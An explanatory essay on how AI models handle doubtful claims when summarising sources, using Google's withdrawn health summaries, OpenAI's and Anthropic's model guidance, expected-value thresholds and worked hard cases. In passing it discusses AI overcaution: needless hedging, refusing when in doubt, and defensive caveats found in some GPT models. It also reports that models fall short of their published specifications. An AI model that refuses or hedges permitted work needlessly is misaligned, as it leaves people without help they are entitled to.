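It's hard to say how much accurate information disappeared. Google said its clinicians had found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. But the complaint was mainly about what the summaries left out. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, told The Guardian that they failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Without that caveat, correct figures can still mislead, as the count of extreme weather events did.

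With a partial refusal, the AI could have kept the useful part of the answer. It might have explained that normal ranges vary between patients and that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease, then added, "I can't tell you whether your result is normal for you." Removing the summary leaves users without that warning or any notice that there was a problem, so someone who had already relied on the figures would have no reason to check them again.

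Ordinary search results are probably a better fallback for some questions but not others. In NPR's test of false narratives, AI summaries presented the falsehood uncritically more often than traditional search results did, while chatbots did so less often. By that measure, replacing a summary with links is an improvement, but the test didn't cover medical questions.

Mathur (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, reports that Google kept other health summaries for searches about cancer and mental health, and defended them by saying they linked to reputable sources. The Guardian had also found an AI Overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend. Hebditch welcomed the removals but objected that Google could switch off one search result at a time without dealing with health summaries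 as a whole. In November 2026, the charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information.

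## Choosing among the remedies

Google removed its misleading liver summaries, although a sentence about the limits of the test might have been enough. An AI assistant faces a similar choice whenever one of its claims looks doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance for their models that is relevant to this choice, though it covers answers in general rather than reports on a source.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

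OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

> confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

Hedging therefore makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer less bad. OpenAI adds that models should still express doubt when it would, or should, affect what the user does, but should first use reasoning and tools to reduce it. The greater the doubt and the possible harm, the more explicit the model should be. By default, it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and state its confidence as a number only on request.

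The examples in the document mostly follow the ranking. One concerns the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of characters that a program computes from the word. A model that doesn't know the hash should say so and recommend a tool. A wrong guess is a violation even if the model says "I believe" first, and it is a worse one without those words.

An example about a hard maths problem fits the ranking less well. OpenAI finds only "minor issues" with a model that tries several approaches and admits it failed, and with one that gives a flawed solution but points out a shaky assumption. Replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, as is confidently giving a wrong solution. How bad it is to give no answer apparently depends on how hard the model has tried, but the ranking treats all cases of "no answer" the same.

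The ranking appears in the October 27, 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has revised several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to the release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), some defaults changed and most of the detailed style guidance was removed.

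In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But the ranking isn't mentioned in the release notes, so it is safest to treat it as OpenAI's position in late 2025.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train Claude. It asks Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to be open about any part of a task it hasn't done well.

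Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but makes exceptions when errors are so harmful that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three can apply when a model reports on a source. A misreported dose can do serious harm, models often miss their own errors, and users may press an assistant to take back an accurate report.

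Anthropic also warns that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to add a caveat whenever in doubt could have the same effect. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way".

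Models don't always follow such guidance. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

### Why a ranking isn't enough

An early version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) said that its general objectives provided only "a partial order on preferences", which settles some clear-cut choices and leaves others open. The ranking of answers has a related weakness. It compares outcomes, but an assistant has to decide what to write before it knows whether its claim is right. Declining guarantees the middle outcome, while hedging leads to the outcome just above it if the claim is right and the one just below it if the claim is wrong. Whether hedging is better than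 declining depends on how likely the claim is to be right and on how much better or worse each outcome is.

To compare the options, we can give each outcome a value. The numbers below are invented, and both columns respect OpenAI's ranking.

| Outcome | Value, ordinary stakes | Value, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 10 | 10 |
| Right and hedged | 7 | 7 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and hedged | −4 | −40 |
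| Wrong and plain | −20 | −200 |

A report on a source is "right" if it is faithful to that source. A claim is hedged if the assistant expresses doubt about its own reading, as in "I think the abstract covers only mild cases." Restoring a "may" from the source doesn't count as hedging here.

Let *p* be the chance that the claim is faithful. At ordinary stakes, the average values of the two ways of answering are:

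> hedged: 7p − 4(1 − p) = 11p − 4
>
> plain: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Declining is worth 0, so hedging beats declining when 11*p* − 4 > 0, that is, when *p* > 4/11. Stating the claim plainly beats hedging when 30*p* − 20 > 11*p* − 4, that is, when *p* > 16/19.

A general formula gives the same results:

> threshold = extra loss ÷ (extra gain + extra loss)

The extra gain is how much better the bolder option does if the claim is faithful, and the extra loss is how much worse it does if the claim isn't. Dropping a hedge gains 10 − 7 = 3 or loses 20 − 4 = 16, so the threshold is 16 ÷ (3 + 16), or about 0.84. When the stakes are high, the losses grow tenfold while the gains stay the same, so every threshold moves closer to certainty.

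| Choice | Ordinary stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge instead of declining | above 4/11 (36%) | above 40/47 (85%) |
| State plainly instead of hedging | above 16/19 (84%) | above 160/163 (98%) |

Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being faithful. At ordinary stakes, hedging it is worth 4.8 on average, which is better than stating it plainly (4) or declining (0). At high stakes, hedging is worth −2.4 and the assistant should decline. OpenAI's ranking doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

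Adam Kalai and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, use the same reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to design tests that don't reward guessing. They suggest that each question should state a confidence level, *t*, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 90%, an error costs 9 points. The average score for answering is then:

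> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gets its best score by following the instruction.

That scoring rule has no hedged answers. Without them, an answer in the invented example would gain 10 if right and lose 20 if wrong, so the assistant should answer only when *p* is above 2/3, or about 67%. At high stakes, *p* would have to be above 20/21, or about 95%. Allowing hedges lowers the threshold for giving any answer, hedged or not, to 36% at ordinary stakes and 85% at high stakes.

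Real users don't state a value of *t*, so the assistant has to infer the stakes from the question. A mistake about the supplement matters less to someone asking for a pub quiz than to a 75-year-old deciding whether to take it.

#### Applying the thresholds to a real checker

The assistant also needs *p*, which it can estimate from the error rates of Hobbs and Hinson's checking program. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them distorted, a claim the program accepts has a 97% chance of being faithful, and a claim it flags still has a 68% chance.

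| Result of the check | Chance the claim is faithful | Best choice, ordinary stakes | Best choice, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 97% | State plainly | Hedge |
| Flagged | 68% | Hedge | Decline |

The same warning can therefore justify a light or a drastic response. These choices apply when the assistant can't learn more about the claim, but it often can, because the source is available.

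They also depend on the hedge preventing most of the harm from an error, which is why a hedged error is valued at −4 instead of −20. In the reliance test described earlier, people followed answers introduced with "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I would answer it's" equally often (68%). If a hedge barely changes what people do, a hedged error might be worth −15. Hedging would then beat declining only when the claim is more than 68% likely to be right, but stating it plainly would already beat hedging above 63%. Hedging would never be the best choice, so the assistant would have to choose between stating the claim plainly and declining.

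### A default order

Rereading the source is often better than deciding based on a guess. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being faithful. At ordinary stakes, the assistant's best option without rereading is to hedge, which is worth 2.6. If the passage settles the matter and supplies the right wording, the assistant can give a plain, faithful answer worth 10, whether or not its draft was correct. Rereading therefore gains 7.4, before subtracting the effort of rereading. At high stakes, the best option without rereading is to decline, which is worth 0, so rereading gains the full 10, and higher stakes are a reason to check more carefully as well as to say less.

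The following order is a proposal based on the evidence for each remedy. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Reread the relevant passage and revise the claim to match it.
2. Look through the rest of the source for qualifiers that limit the claim, and restore any that would change what the reader concludes.
3. If the available text doesn't support the claim at that level of detail, narrow it to what the text does support.
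4. If no supported claim would answer part of the question, decline that part and answer the rest.
5. Tell the reader about anything left out that could change their conclusion, and why.

The assistant should stop as soon as the claim is faithful, and go to the last step only if it has dropped something important.

The main argument for this order is that each remedy gives up more of the source's information than the one before it. An assistant that starts by declining may withhold something it could have reported correctly from the source.

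Revising a claim and restoring its qualifiers are separate steps because a claim can match one passage in its source and still mislead. A report's summary might state that a new bus lane cut journey times by a fifth, while a note ten pages later adds that the researchers measured only weekday mornings. Someone who checked the claim against only the summary would miss that limit.

An assistant can still hedge, but only if rereading the passage has failed to settle the point. If one reading is more likely than another and the stakes are ordinary, the assistant can give that reading and say that it is its own interpretation. It should never hedge a claim that the passage plainly contradicts, because *p* is then close to zero.

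Published guidance supports parts of this order. OpenAI tells its models to look for missing information in the context and in trusted sources before asking the user. If a model can't carry out an instruction, it should generally say so and try to follow the rest, which is much like declining in part. The last step resembles Anthropic's request that Claude be open about parts of a task it hasn't done well.

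This should be a default, and the assistant should be able to skip a step that would do harm. But one part should be a firm rule. In its answer, the assistant must not attribute a claim to a source that contradicts it. An outsider can check whether the assistant obeys by comparing the answer with the source, without knowing how confident the model was or what value it gave each outcome.

### Cost, poor estimates and needless caution

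An assistant that rechecked every claim would be slower and more expensive, but it could save time and computation by rereading the source only for claims that the checker flags. At ordinary stakes, a claim that the checker accepts is already worth 9.1 when the assistant states it plainly, so rereading can add at most 0.9. For a flagged claim, the best option without rereading is worth about 3.5, so rereading can add up to 6.5. In the example above, the assistant would reread the source for 240 of 1,000 claims.

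Rereading only the claims the checker rejected would let through the 23 distorted claims it accepted. At high stakes, rereading an accepted claim could add up to 4.4, so rereading all of them makes more sense. The choice also depends on how soon the reader needs the answer. A person waiting for a contract summary will probably accept a few more seconds, while someone following a live news event may prefer a short extract from the source to a carefully checked paraphrase.

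A more serious objection is that the estimates of *p* may be badly wrong, which makes the threshold calculation least safe at high stakes, where people would most want to rely on it. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a claim is faithful when the chance is only 75%. It will state the claim plainly at either level of stakes. At ordinary stakes the plain claim is worth 2.5, compared with about 4.3 for hedging. At high stakes it is worth −42.5, compared with 0 for declining.

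The order reduces this problem because the early steps don't need a probability. The assistant checks whether it has the passage and whether the passage supports the claim. It can still misread the passage. A developer can use human-labelled examples to measure how often this happens, as Godbole and Jia advise for checkers. When the possible harm is serious and nobody has measured this, the assistant should show the reader the passage itself.

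The order might also make assistants too cautious. Asking a model to look for missing qualifiers could produce the defensive writing that Liao and colleagues found in recent GPT models, and each additional check gives the model another chance to add a qualifier.

Two limits should help. An assistant must restore a qualifier only if it corresponds to words in the source, and should mention an omission only if it could change the reader's conclusion. The second limit is close to OpenAI's rule of thumb that an assistant should express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does.

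Companies also have a commercial reason to remove caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. This could improve answers, since many caveats are redundant, but the release note doesn't distinguish between caveats the model adds and caveats that come from a source. If training rewards answers for having fewer caveats of either kind, a model may learn to drop a source's caveat, such as "The effect may not hold in patients over 70", along with the redundant ones.

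### Hard cases

#### A source that is wrong

Suppose someone pastes in a leaflet stating that antibiotics cure flu and asks for a summary. Flu is a viral infection, so the leaflet is wrong. But *p* is the chance that the assistant's report is faithful to the leaflet, and it is nearly 100% for "The leaflet states that antibiotics cure flu." If the assistant lets the leaflet's error lower *p*, it will hedge or decline even though it could report the leaflet correctly. The assistant should state the claim plainly, attribute it to the leaflet and add a separate disclaimer.

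If the user instead asks, "How long should I take antibiotics for my flu?", the assistant should correct the false premise that antibiotics treat flu, because the question is about treatment, as in the bleach example.

#### A limit of one line

A strict length limit forces the assistant to leave most of a source out. The supplement abstract fits into a fairly short line:

> Linked to lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension; may not hold over 70.

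This leaves out the size of the fall, the number of adults and the length of the trial. Those details are useful, but the association and its limits matter more to a reader who wants to know whether the supplement might help them. For a reader comparing several trials, the number of adults might be worth including instead.

With only eight words, the assistant can't fit both the finding and the warning about age. "Supplement linked to lower blood pressure in adults" widens the scope to all adults and omits the doubt about older patients. "Trial tests supplement in adults with mild hypertension" leaves out the result, so it is less informative but can't mislead anyone about the result. A reader who wants to know more can open the abstract. The assistant has no room to disclose the omission either, so it has to rely on a link to the source for that.

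If a line is too short to hold both a finding and the caveat that changes its meaning, the line should give the topic instead, even though this is frustrating for a developer whose product is meant to save people from opening sources.

#### A drug dose

Suppose the leaflet for an invented medicine reads as follows:

> Adults: 10 mg once a day. Adults with reduced kidney function: 5 mg once a day.

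A draft answer reports only the 10 mg dose. That sentence matches the leaflet exactly, so it would pass a check against the leaflet, but the second step of the order finds the separate dose for people with kidney problems. The assistant should report both doses, preferably quoting the two lines next to its answer.

Now suppose the user has sent a photograph in which a fold in the paper hides the number in the first line. Narrowing is a poor remedy here, because "a low daily dose" gives the user nothing to act on safely, and they may fill in a number themselves. OpenAI's general advice to use round numbers for uncertain quantities doesn't help either. It suits OpenAI's example, the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, but an approximate dose can be dangerous. The assistant should decline to give the number.

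In a similar example from OpenAI, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The right response is to say that the label is hard to read and ask for the name. Guessing ibuprofen is a violation, and so is replying only "I can't answer that." For the folded leaflet, the assistant could write, "A fold hides the standard adult dose. The leaflet gives 5 mg once a day for adults with reduced kidney function. Could you flatten the page and send another photo, or check the dose with a pharmacist?"

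The assistant could also search elsewhere. According to Releasebot, since November 2026 developers have been able to use versions of OpenAI's models that search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Such a system might find the usual dose of a real medicine, but the assistant would have to attribute that dose to the source it came from and not to the user's leaflet, which may describe another strength or form of the drug.

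Declining to give a dose can also do harm, which the invented values leave out, because someone who can't find out how much to take may skip a medicine they need. If declining were worth −5 instead of 0, hedging would beat it at high stakes when *p* exceeded 35/47 (74%) instead of 85%. It would be risky to conclude that the assistant should guess more doses. When it declines, it should ask for another photo and suggest a pharmacist, because both make declining less harmful.

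#### A passage with two fair readings

Suppose a sports club has this rule:

> Members may bring a guest on weekdays and Saturdays before noon.

If a rule allows guests "on weekdays and Saturdays before noon," a member may ask whether they can bring a friend on Tuesday at three. The friend can come if "before noon" applies only to Saturdays, but not if it applies to weekdays as well. If the rest of the rules never mention guests, rereading them won't settle which is meant, and revising the answer to fit one reading would hide the ambiguity.

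If each reading has a 50% chance of being right, choosing one and hedging it is worth 1.5 at ordinary stakes, a little better than declining. But the assistant can instead describe both readings, which is certain to be faithful, and state firmly only what they have in common: "You can bring a guest on weekdays before noon. The rule is unclear about weekday afternoons, because 'before noon' may apply only to Saturdays. I'd ask the club."

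OpenAI lets its models guess what an ambiguous question means if they state the assumption. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, for instance, a model can list those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. That works because the user knows which Rochester they meant, but the club member doesn't know what the rule's author meant, so they can't correct a wrong guess until a receptionist turns their friend away.

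Nearly any sentence can be read in more than one way, so describing every possible reading would make most answers tedious. The assistant should mention a second reading only when a reasonable person might hold it and it would lead to a different answer. If the member had asked about Tuesday at ten, both readings would allow the visit, so a plain yes would be enough.

#### A source the assistant can't open

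Suppose a user sends a link to a newspaper article and asks what it says about a proposed change to parking charges. The page won't load, so the assistant has only the headline in a search result, "Council to vote on parking charges", and some general knowledge about the town.

The assistant should first try to get the text another way, perhaps by asking the user to paste it in. If that fails, it can report the headline, because the available text supports that much. It can then explain that the page didn't load and decline to describe the rest of the article.

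The thresholds seem to allow more than this. The assistant might estimate a 50% chance that the article describes an increase, since councils often vote to raise charges. At ordinary stakes, saying "I think the article describes an increase" would then be better than declining. But a reader will probably assume that an assistant describing an article has read it, and may not discount the claim much. A hedged error would then do more harm than a value of −4 reflects. If its value were −10, hedging would be better than declining only if the chance of being right were above 59%.

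The assistant can avoid the problem by not attributing its guess to the article: "I couldn't open the article. The headline mentions a vote on parking charges. Councils often raise these charges, but I don't know whether this one plans to." The user can tell that the last sentence is general knowledge and doesn't come from the newspaper.
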